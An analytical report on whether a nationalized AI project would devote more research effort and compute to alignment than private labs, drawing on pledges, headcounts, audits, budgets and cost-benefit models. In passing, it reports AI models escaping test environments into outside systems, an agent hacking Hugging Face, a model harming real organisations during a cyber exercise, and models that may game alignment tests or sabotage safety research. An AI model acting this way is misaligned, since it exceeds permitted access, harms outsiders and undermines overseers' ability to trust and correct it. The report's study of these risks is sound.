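# Would a Nationalized AI Project Spend More or Less on Alignment than Private Labs?

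## What is being compared

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable AI models and decide how to divide their research between making those models stronger and making them safe. If a government took over the development of advanced AI, it would make that decision instead. Motives don't settle how much safety research either would do, though people often start from them when arguing about whether a takeover would be good for safety. Some argue that companies would skimp on safety because they want profit, others that governments would skimp even more because they want weapons. Comparing the two requires specifying what counts as safety research, who controls it and what "more" would mean.

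### Alignment and who does it

Alignment is research and engineering meant to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. Small failures already happen. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into outside computer systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar testing incidents.

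In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "alignment research" for work on what AI systems are motivated to do, on the incentives that make them cooperate, and on overseeing and monitoring them. This definition excludes plenty of worthwhile safety work, such as improving cyber defences or disease surveillance to protect the rest of the world from a rogue system. The distinction matters particularly for governments, because a state may spend very sensibly on guarding its models from foreign spies and stockpiling vaccines against engineered viruses without funding any alignment research.

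People used to do nearly all alignment research, so its size depended on hiring. AI research labor, the research that AI models do themselves, is limited mainly by the computing power they are given. Models already grade other models' outputs during training, label the internal parts of neural networks, and read transcripts for signs that a model is only pretending to be aligned. Carlsmith expects later models to run the whole process, from coming up with the idea to interpreting the experiment. A project can't hire a thousand good alignment researchers in a month, but it can reassign chips much more quickly. Whoever has the authority to reassign them sets the alignment share, which is the fraction of the project's research effort, human and AI, that goes to alignment.

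### The window

Carlsmith's argument rests on two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI models speed up research on making AI stronger, which produces better models that speed up the research further. In the safety loop, people use models they can already use safely to help make stronger models safe to use, then repeat the process with those stronger models. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. If capabilities research can use vast amounts of fast AI labor while alignment research still depends on human labor, developers will probably end up with systems they cannot control, unless they hold back for a long time.

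The safety loop could do the most good while AI is good enough to speed up alignment research but not yet able to cause a catastrophe on its own. Carlsmith calls this period the "sweet spot"; this report calls it the window. Its length depends partly on what people do, since better safeguards keep stronger models harmless for longer and a developer can slow down once inside. The strategy is to reach the window, stay in it as long as possible, get the models to do their best work, and have them do an enormous amount of safety research.

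The split of effort matters so much in this period because the same models, running on the same chips, can either search for flaws in a model's training or look for ways to make its successor stronger. Work on the successor also brings the end of the period closer, so a low alignment share both leaves alignment work undone and shortens the time left to do it. The period may start soon. In early June 2026, Anthropic warned that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

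There may be no window. Models might become dangerous before they become useful for alignment, or progress might be so fast that the window is too short to matter. Carlsmith takes seriously three further objections: people may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, power-seeking models may sabotage the research, and any model strong enough to help may be strong enough to take over. Some critics go further and argue that humans must make radical progress on alignment before they can safely hand over any of the work. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longstanding AI safety organization, think that people as they are now can't make that progress, and that humanity should enhance human intelligence first. If these critics are right, a developer could put half its machine labor into alignment and get little from it, and a government's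 power to stop development would matter far more than its research budget.

If they are wrong, or at least not obviously right, one of the more practical worries on Carlsmith's list becomes pressing, which is that the relevant institutions won't put enough resources into the work. Ownership bears more directly on this worry than on the others.

### How far state control can go

A government could buy or seize an AI company, which is what "nationalization" usually suggests, or it could choose a much weaker arrangement. The weaker arrangements differ in how much say the government gets over researchers and chips.

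The weakest arrangement is a voluntary accord. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of text. Mascellino describes its four layers. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirement, and the companies still decide how much to spend.

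The government can own shares in a company without controlling it. The US government already owns 10% of the chipmaker Intel. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. A 5% shareholder without a board seat collects dividends but has almost no say in what the researchers do. A government with half the shares, voting rights and seats on the board would have much more say.

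Contracts and orders can give a government more control over a company than a small stake does. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted guarantees that they would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to end a contract worth up to $200 million, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to compel it through the Korean War-era Defense Production Act, according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The government owned no part of Anthropic at the time. Soft nationalization is the usual name for this kind of control, in which a government uses contracts, orders, licences or share stakes while the companies stay formally private. It can build up in small steps and may never be announced.

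A merged project under government direction would be a still stronger form of nationalization. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts one in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. In this prediction, the leading labs merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's), Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power, and the US government takes charge. Companies might survive as contractors inside such a project, but not in a state-owned laboratory, where the government would employ the researchers, own the computing power and set the research plan itself.

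This ranking is rough because ownership and control don't always go together. For alignment, the useful test is who decides what the staff and chips work on. Development counts as nationalized when a government owns the project or makes that decision. By that standard, an order under the Defense Production Act could do more to nationalize development than a large shareholding.

### Three meanings of "more"

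The quantity that ought to matter for safety is useful alignment effort, and it has three factors:

$$\text{useful alignment effort} = \text{alignment share} \times \text{total research effort} \times \text{quality of the work}$$

Total research effort counts both human and AI research labor over the same period. Quality is how much a unit of alignment work helps. It depends on how good the researchers are, whether they can study the strongest models, and whether they are repeating what another team has already done in secret.

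Suppose the private labs together have 500 units of research effort and devote 5% of it to alignment, or 25 units. A state project replaces them but has only 300 units, perhaps because some researchers refuse to work for the government. At the same 5%, it would do only 15 units of alignment research. To match the labs, it would have to devote about 8.3% of its effort to alignment. So a government could raise the alignment share by half, to 7.5%, and truthfully say that it takes safety more seriously than the companies did, but still do less alignment research than they did, at 22.5 units.

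Quality can turn the result around again. The table sets the labs, with their quality fixed at 1, beside two imaginary state projects.

| | Private labs | State project A | State project B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research effort | 500 | 300 | 300 |
| Alignment share | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Alignment effort | 25 | 21 | 27 |
| Quality of the work | 1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Useful alignment effort | 25 | 27.3 | 21.6 |

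Project A does less alignment research than the labs, but its research is better, and so is its overall result. Project B does more alignment research than the labs but has a worse overall result. Both have a higher alignment share than the labs, so they would both look better if we compared only shares. If we counted only units of effort, we would wrongly choose Project B.

The share still matters because Carlsmith's two loops are in a race, which the formula leaves out. Alignment has to keep up with capabilities research. If we assume for simplicity that all effort outside alignment goes to capabilities, the labs put 475 units into making AI stronger, while a state project that just matches their 25 units of alignment puts in 275, about 42% less. The state project does the same amount of alignment work and would probably have more time to use it. A smaller project could even do somewhat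 less alignment research than the labs and leave the world safer, provided that no rival elsewhere filled the gap, which is a large proviso. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that every developer has its own capabilities and its own safety margin, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. Merging the American labs would leave fewer developers, but still more than one.

### The debate in late 2026

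The American debate over nationalizing AI intensified in 2026, but it has mostly been about things other than alignment spending. In late February the Pentagon carried out its threat to blacklist Anthropic, and OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal within hours. Altman then defended the deal in a question-and-answer session on X, covered in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026), where he said it might have been better for a government project to build advanced AI.

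In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares. The shares would go into a public fund that would give the public dividends, voting rights and board seats. A few days later, Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI companies too, and that it would be "a beautiful thing". That same morning, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, had warned that nationalizing AI would speed up a fusion of corporate and government power. Lichtenberg cites an estimate from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized".

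By autumn Trump had ruled out nationalizing the leading labs, but when TIME asked him about taking shares in them, he said "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The accord signed that same week also points away from nationalization, since Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

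Sanders had meanwhile moved toward much stricter control of AI. In September he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require federal approval before companies deploy advanced systems. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Under the bill, the government would decide which development and deployment to allow, while companies would still do the research.

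Outside government, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, and that the state should use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies outright, without paying their owners. Ackerman treats this as a question of sovereignty. In June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer objected equally to "hard" nationalization, where the state owns the companies, and to "soft" versions such as equity stakes, because officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches survive, harming innovation, competition and free speech.

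Hardly any of this concerns alignment spending. The accord lists alignment as something to monitor but doesn't set an amount of research. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest, since its supporters fear losing control of AI, but its tools are a ban, a pause and a licence. Even if Ackerman and Thierer are right about sovereignty or innovation, their arguments don't show whether a state project would give alignment 2% of its effort or 20%. Only one point in the debate, made in passing, bears on that share. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts the value of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion. A government that held such a stake would have a financial reason to want the company to grow, and so would face some of the same commercial pressure that people hope nationalization would remove.

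## What companies and governments spend on alignment now

Outsiders have to infer what share of its resources a private lab spends on alignment, mostly from publications, job titles and leaks about which teams got chips. Governments publish budgets, but much of what they call AI safety spending pays for testing and security rather than alignment research.

### Papers and people

The simplest approach is to count what the labs publish. Lennart Finke did this in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), using 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate from each title the probability that the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no. For each company, Finke fitted a line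 with a few bends to show how the likelihood that a publication was about safety changed over time.

OpenAI's share was rising. DeepMind's was rising slightly, though much of its output concerned applications and experimental capabilities. Anthropic's was falling, which Finke called the biggest surprise in the data. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally.

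This conclusion rests on very little data. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post changes a typical year's share by about 17 percentage points. The language model was given only titles. The analysis also counts a two-page note as much as a year-long project, which Finke considered its biggest fault.

When Finke reposted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on a forum, a commenter objected that Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program seemed to have missed. If Anthropic put 20 pieces on its main research page in a year, 8 of them about safety, and another 12 safety pieces only on the alignment blog, Finke's method would put safety's share of the company's publications at 40% instead of 62.5%. Finke accepted the objection and said a second version would probably be necessary.

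The other objection, which is harder to fix, is that labs rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a stronger model, but are often happy to publish safety research. A lab might have 100 alignment researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, each of whom finishes one project a year. If it publishes all the alignment projects and a tenth of the capabilities projects, alignment makes up 53% of its papers (100 of 190) but only 10% of its research. Finke had assumed that labs would at least publish successful capabilities results after about six months. The commenter replied that they mostly don't, and that only non-public data could answer the question.

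These errors push in opposite directions, and nobody outside the labs can say which is larger. They also make the trends unreliable. If OpenAI published less of its capabilities research as the money at stake grew, the safety share of its publications would have risen even if nobody had moved to safety work.

Counting people avoids the publication problem. Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), gave what it called a rough estimate of how many people work on AI safety. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, puts the numbers at roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together.

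The 3.4% is probably too low as a share of research, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If 40% of employees did research, the 373 people would make up about 8.5% of the researchers. The 3.4% could also be too high as a measure of alignment. Somebody who builds filters to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas does useful full-time safety work, but it isn't alignment. Other people spend part of the week shaping a model's behaviour during training and the rest making it a better product, and an outsider has no good way to divide up their time.

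A headcount also leaves out AI research labor. A lab could employ 8% of its researchers on alignment but give them only 1% of its chips, and as models take over more of the research, the share of chips would matter more than the share of researchers. A measure of alignment effort in the window should therefore include computing power. The best-documented case is a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

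In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than humanity combined. Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people.

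OpenAI's Superalignment team never got close to the 20% of the company's computing power it was promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. OpenAI's leaders reset the computing budget every quarter and gave the team far less than the promised amount. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but the leaders routinely turned down the team's requests, and it had to give up some of its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only around 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

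Kahn's sources were anonymous, and many feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike said much the same in public after resigning, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Five sources said the team's trouble getting chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost the power struggle that followed. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing inside the company to win arguments over chips. But another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

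The pledge was also badly defined. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the chips arriving at the end. Under every reading, the percentage applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. The table shows each reading as a share of the company's total computing power, using invented totals that start at 100 units in the first year and double every year.

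| Reading of the pledge | Units per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% each year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Most of it in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

On the most generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full while giving the team only 2.5% of its chips by the fourth year. On the least generous reading, the 1% to 2% that the New Yorker reported would have been on schedule for the first year. OpenAI dissolved the team long before the four years were up, so we can't know whether it would have delivered late. To make a useful pledge, OpenAI would have had to commit a fixed share of its current computing power, specify which projects counted, and let somebody outside the company check.

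OpenAI's later commitments are vaguer, and none sets a percentage. When Leike left, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models already in development over theoretical approaches to controlling much stronger ones. When the New Yorker asked about safety two years later, Altman said the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, after an OpenAI agent under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The slowdown was a bigger concession than any of the earlier statements. It could well raise the alignment share for a while, since people who have stopped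 training a new model can work on fixing the old one.

Anthropic's promises are no easier to price, because its current spending on alignment is unknown. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that outside evaluators would get employee-like access to the company, as part of a push to "redouble efforts on our safety and alignment work" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

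A month later Amodei defended the company's record against Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, by listing things it had done for safety at real commercial cost. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It includes supporting a California AI safety law, strict filters against biological weapons, delaying the release of a model called Mythos, the fight with the Pentagon, and refusing to sell to China-based companies. Almost none of these is alignment research, though they may all have been good decisions, and a company could do every one while using only 1% of its chips for alignment. Calvin's own list included heavy internal use of computing power to speed up AI research, which Amodei regards as ordinary business.

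### Whether the effort is enough

Even if the labs published what share of their resources goes to alignment, we wouldn't know whether the work was good or whether there was enough of it for the models they were building. Two groups of outsiders have tried to judge that more directly.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

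Only four of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concern existential safety, the heading closest to alignment, and the grades there were worse. The index's two-page summary gives Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, DeepMind a D and everyone else an F. The reviewers doubted that two of the main research approaches would be enough even if they worked, because both might reveal that a model has bad intentions, but "detection is not prevention". These approaches are interpretability, which looks inside a model to see how it reaches its answers, and monitoring a model's written reasoning.

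The overall grade is weak evidence of how much a company spends on alignment. Meta could improve its score by protecting whistleblowers better, and several companies could improve theirs by publishing a safety framework, without doing any more alignment research. The index is more useful for companies at the bottom of the table. Its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is consistent with Olson's count of two or three people. They also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

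METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, has examined one company, Anthropic, in more depth. It reviews parts of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Given Anthropic's reputation and top grade, one would expect alignment to be in the best shape there, unless Finke's doubts about its recent output are right.

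In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models had been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

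A model that is safe because it is weak stops being safe when it gets stronger, and Anthropic is working to make its model stronger. The reassuring part of the review will therefore stop applying, however much the company has spent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, pointed out that Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". It also described a clearer case of ineffective spending, in which one of the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for chemical and biological misuse, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. That was a failure to guard against misuse rather than a failure of alignment, but money can be wasted on a faulty alignment method in the same way.

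METR had found a similar pattern before. Reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research, but said the report's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it hadn't had other evidence, including its own tests. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the risk low, but thought that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

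People disagree about how far to trust METR. The October review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too socially close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Even a perfectly independent METR would have trouble publishing its evidence. METR got extensive access to private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

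Nobody has a settled way to measure the alignment this money is supposed to produce. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it's hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game those tests. In the formula for useful alignment effort, quality is the factor we know least about. One commenter on Finke's post put it at roughly zero for every lab, and thought the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams because the companies would be easier to shut down. That seems too strong, since the labs' researchers do catch real failures, which is necessary for fixing them. But the published evidence doesn't show that quality is high.

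### What governments buy

Government spending is easier to find than company spending, but harder to classify. Alignment research includes studying whether a model hides its intentions and how to keep a dishonest model from doing damage, but not guarding models against spies or testing whether a model can help make a virus.

The UK AI Security Institute was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. That year it reported funding of about £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. The money pays for research on alignment and on controlling models that may not be aligned. It also pays for tests of chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, work on safeguards against misuse, and studies of AI's effects on society, so the alignment part is well below £66 million.

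This testing can turn into alignment research. In 2026 the institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published an incident report in August, and in October it and Anthropic each published an investigation into why this had happened. Anthropic's alignment team wrote the company's report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The original exercise would have been budgeted as cyber testing, but it gave alignment researchers nine real failures to study. It also harmed outsiders, and the institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

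The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which is the closest thing to a government budget solely for alignment. It gives outside researchers grants and access to computing power. It started in July 2025 with £15 million, and the total had reached £27 million by February 2026. Some of this money comes from charities and companies, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds long-shot science, has a separate £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It started from the idea of an AI "gatekeeper". People write a mathematical model of a system, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what must not happen there. An AI proposes an action, and the gatekeeper allows it only with a proof, or at least a calculated bound on the risk, showing that it meets the requirement. The programme is a bet on one approach,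 which works only where people can describe the world and the danger precisely enough to prove things about them, but it is still alignment research.

The American equivalent of the UK institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024. The center mainly tests models, including Chinese ones, for security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and it helps develop standards, so little of this money can be going to alignment.

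DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work related to alignment for years. Its Explainable AI programme, which ended in 2021, tried to make models' decisions understandable to the people relying on them, an aim similar to that of modern interpretability. Another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, developed defences against inputs that an enemy designs to fool a model. A newer one, AI Quantified, funds research into mathematical guarantees about when a system's abilities will hold up. Some of this work could help with alignment, but a system that resists inputs designed to fool it can still pursue a goal its developers never intended.

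The largest sum by far goes to the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the US Energy Department to speed up scientific research with AI. In July 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it and had picked 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). If the whole sum went to those projects, they would get about $18 million each on average, more than Congress allowed for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2024. Some of the projects may well include work on making models reliable, since scientists need accurate results, but it would be wrong to count the $5 billion, or any particular share of it, as alignment spending.

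| Programme | Money | What it mainly buys | Alignment research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year (2025) | Testing, safeguards, some research | In part |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in total (February 2026) | Grants to outside researchers | Yes, with some private money |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million over several years | Mathematical guarantees for AI | Yes, one approach |
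| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million (2024) | Testing and standards | Little |
| Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion (2026) | Science done with AI | Not its purpose |

### Why these budgets don't predict a state project

None of these government programmes builds frontier models, so none of them has an alignment share to compare with the labs'. The United States allowed $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and committed $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, so the center got about 0.2% as much. That percentage doesn't show that the government doesn't care about alignment, or that an American state project would neglect it even more than the labs do. The same calculation gives the Alignment Project a share of 100%, and nobody thinks a British state lab would spend its whole budget on alignment.

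A government that doesn't own the models might also spend little on alignment because it thinks the companies should pay to make their own products safe. Governments don't usually pay for airlines' maintenance, but we can't infer from that how well they maintain their own military planes. If the state owned the models, it couldn't expect anyone else to pay.

Britain's generous alignment funding doesn't show what it would do as a developer, because governments that fund alignment from outside have never had to give up progress on their own models to do it. When the UK funds an alignment grant, it gives up £1 million or less that it might have spent on hospitals, but no progress on a British frontier model, because there isn't one. A developer in the window gives up progress on its next model, and it loses more by doing so if a rival is close behind.

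A university team with a grant can prove theorems and experiment on open models, but it usually can't see how a lab trained its strongest model or rerun part of the training to find out what went wrong. The UK institute has more access than most outside groups, but it still depends on companies to grant it. A nationalized project would have that access from the start, which could make each hour of its alignment work more useful than an hour of grant-funded research.

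A state that took over the labs would inherit their researchers, chips and division of work. At first, it would devote the same share of resources to alignment as the companies had, perhaps a few percent. Officials would then have to decide how to respond when an alignment team asked for more chips, a kind of request that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down.

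## Commercial pressure and who bears the cost of a disaster

Giving an alignment team more chips adds safety but slows progress. The main economic argument for nationalization is that officials would accept this tradeoff more often than executives do, because they would count a much larger loss if something went wrong. A company can lose no more than it is worth. If its model does $50 trillion of damage, the company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose their investment, and everybody else bears the rest. A state answers for its whole population, so it has reason to count all of the damage.

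### How much each owner should spend

Suppose a developer thinks that, without any alignment spending, the chance of a disaster is $p_0$, and that spending $x$ billion dollars on alignment cuts the chance to $p_0 e^{-kx}$. The number $k$ measures how well the spending works. If $L$ is the loss the developer counts, also in billions, its expected total cost is

$$x + p_0 e^{-kx} L$$

It should keep adding money as long as another dollar reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. This stops being true at

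$$x^* = \frac{\ln(k \, p_0 \, L)}{k}$$

If $k \, p_0 \, L$ is less than 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending and the best amount is zero.

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. With $k = 1$ and $p_0 = 0.1$, a 10% chance of disaster, a company that counts a loss of $1 trillion should spend about $4.6 billion, and a state that counts a loss of $100 trillion should spend about $9.2 billion. The state has a hundred times as much to lose but spends only twice as much, because each billion removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so there is soon little left to remove. The state's extra spending still cuts the chance of disaster a hundredfold, from the company's 0.1% to 0.001%.

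Now suppose the state thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% instead of 10%. Its best spending falls to $4.6 billion, the same as the company's, because it would lose a hundred times more in a disaster but thinks one is a hundred times less likely. If the company was right about the risk, the public is no safer under the state than it was under the company. So to predict whether a government would spend more, we need to know how likely its officials think a disaster is, as well as how much it has to lose.

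The gap between the two owners depends heavily on $k$, as the table shows. Each amount is the best total spending, in billions of dollars.

| What the first $1 billion does | Company, loss $1 trillion, risk 10% | State, loss $100 trillion, risk 10% | State, loss $100 trillion, risk 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by about 63% ($k = 1$) | 4.6 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| Cuts the risk by about 10% ($k = 0.1$) | 23 | 69 | 23 |
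| Cuts the risk by about 1% ($k = 0.01$) | 0 | 461 | 0 |

The economic argument for nationalization is strongest when alignment is expensive, because a selfish company would give up on it while a government worried about disaster would spend hundreds of billions. If alignment is cheap, ownership hardly matters, since even a selfish company would pay for most of what is needed.

Shareholders and executives would also die in a large enough catastrophe, so a company's owners have more at stake than their money. If managers counted the lives of a million shareholders at $10 million each, the company's loss would rise from $1 trillion to $11 trillion. At $k = 1$, its optimal spending would then rise from $4.6 billion to $7 billion, which would close about half the gap with the state's spending. Company law doesn't require managers to think this way, but some founders plainly worry about dying.

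A state also counts more of the benefits. When a company delays a model, it loses some sales, but the public loses the medicines and cheaper goods that the model would have produced, and most of their value would never have gone to the company. If each billion moved to alignment costs the public $c$ billion in delayed benefits, the best amount to spend on alignment becomes $\ln(k \, p_0 \, L / c)/k$. With $k = 1$ and $c = 10$, the state spends $6.9 billion instead of $9.2 billion, and with $c = 100$ it is back at $4.6 billion. A government that saw AI mainly as a source of growth could use the same reasoning to justify hurrying.

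### Jones's estimate for a whole country

The economist Charles I. Jones has tried to put real numbers into a calculation like this one. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a typical person divides income between consumption and spending to reduce a single risk of extinction, which either happens at the end of the period or never does. The risk falls with spending in the same way as in the formula above, except that no amount of money can remove part of it:

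$$\delta(x) = (1-\phi)\,\delta_0 + \phi\,\delta_0 \, e^{-\alpha N x}$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $\phi$ is the fraction that spending can remove, $N$ is the number of people, $x$ is what each of them spends, and $\alpha$ is how well the spending works.

Jones sets the risk at 1% over ten years. He assumes that half of it is removable and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, which is about what US agencies use when they write safety rules and roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. He gives no weight to future generations, so the calculation reflects only the self-interest of people alive today.

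On these assumptions, the best spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the best spending falls to 8.3%, and if it is 0.1%, to zero. With the initial risk at 1%, counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best spending to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. But in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

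The 15.8% looks too high by the paper's own values. GDP per person is about $85,000, so ten years at 15.8% costs each person about $134,000. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The discrepancy seems to arise because a period lasts ten years, but the equations count only one year of the consumption that people give up. If we count all ten, the first dollar buys roughly 40 cents' worth of safety on the baseline assumptions, and the best amount to spend is zero.

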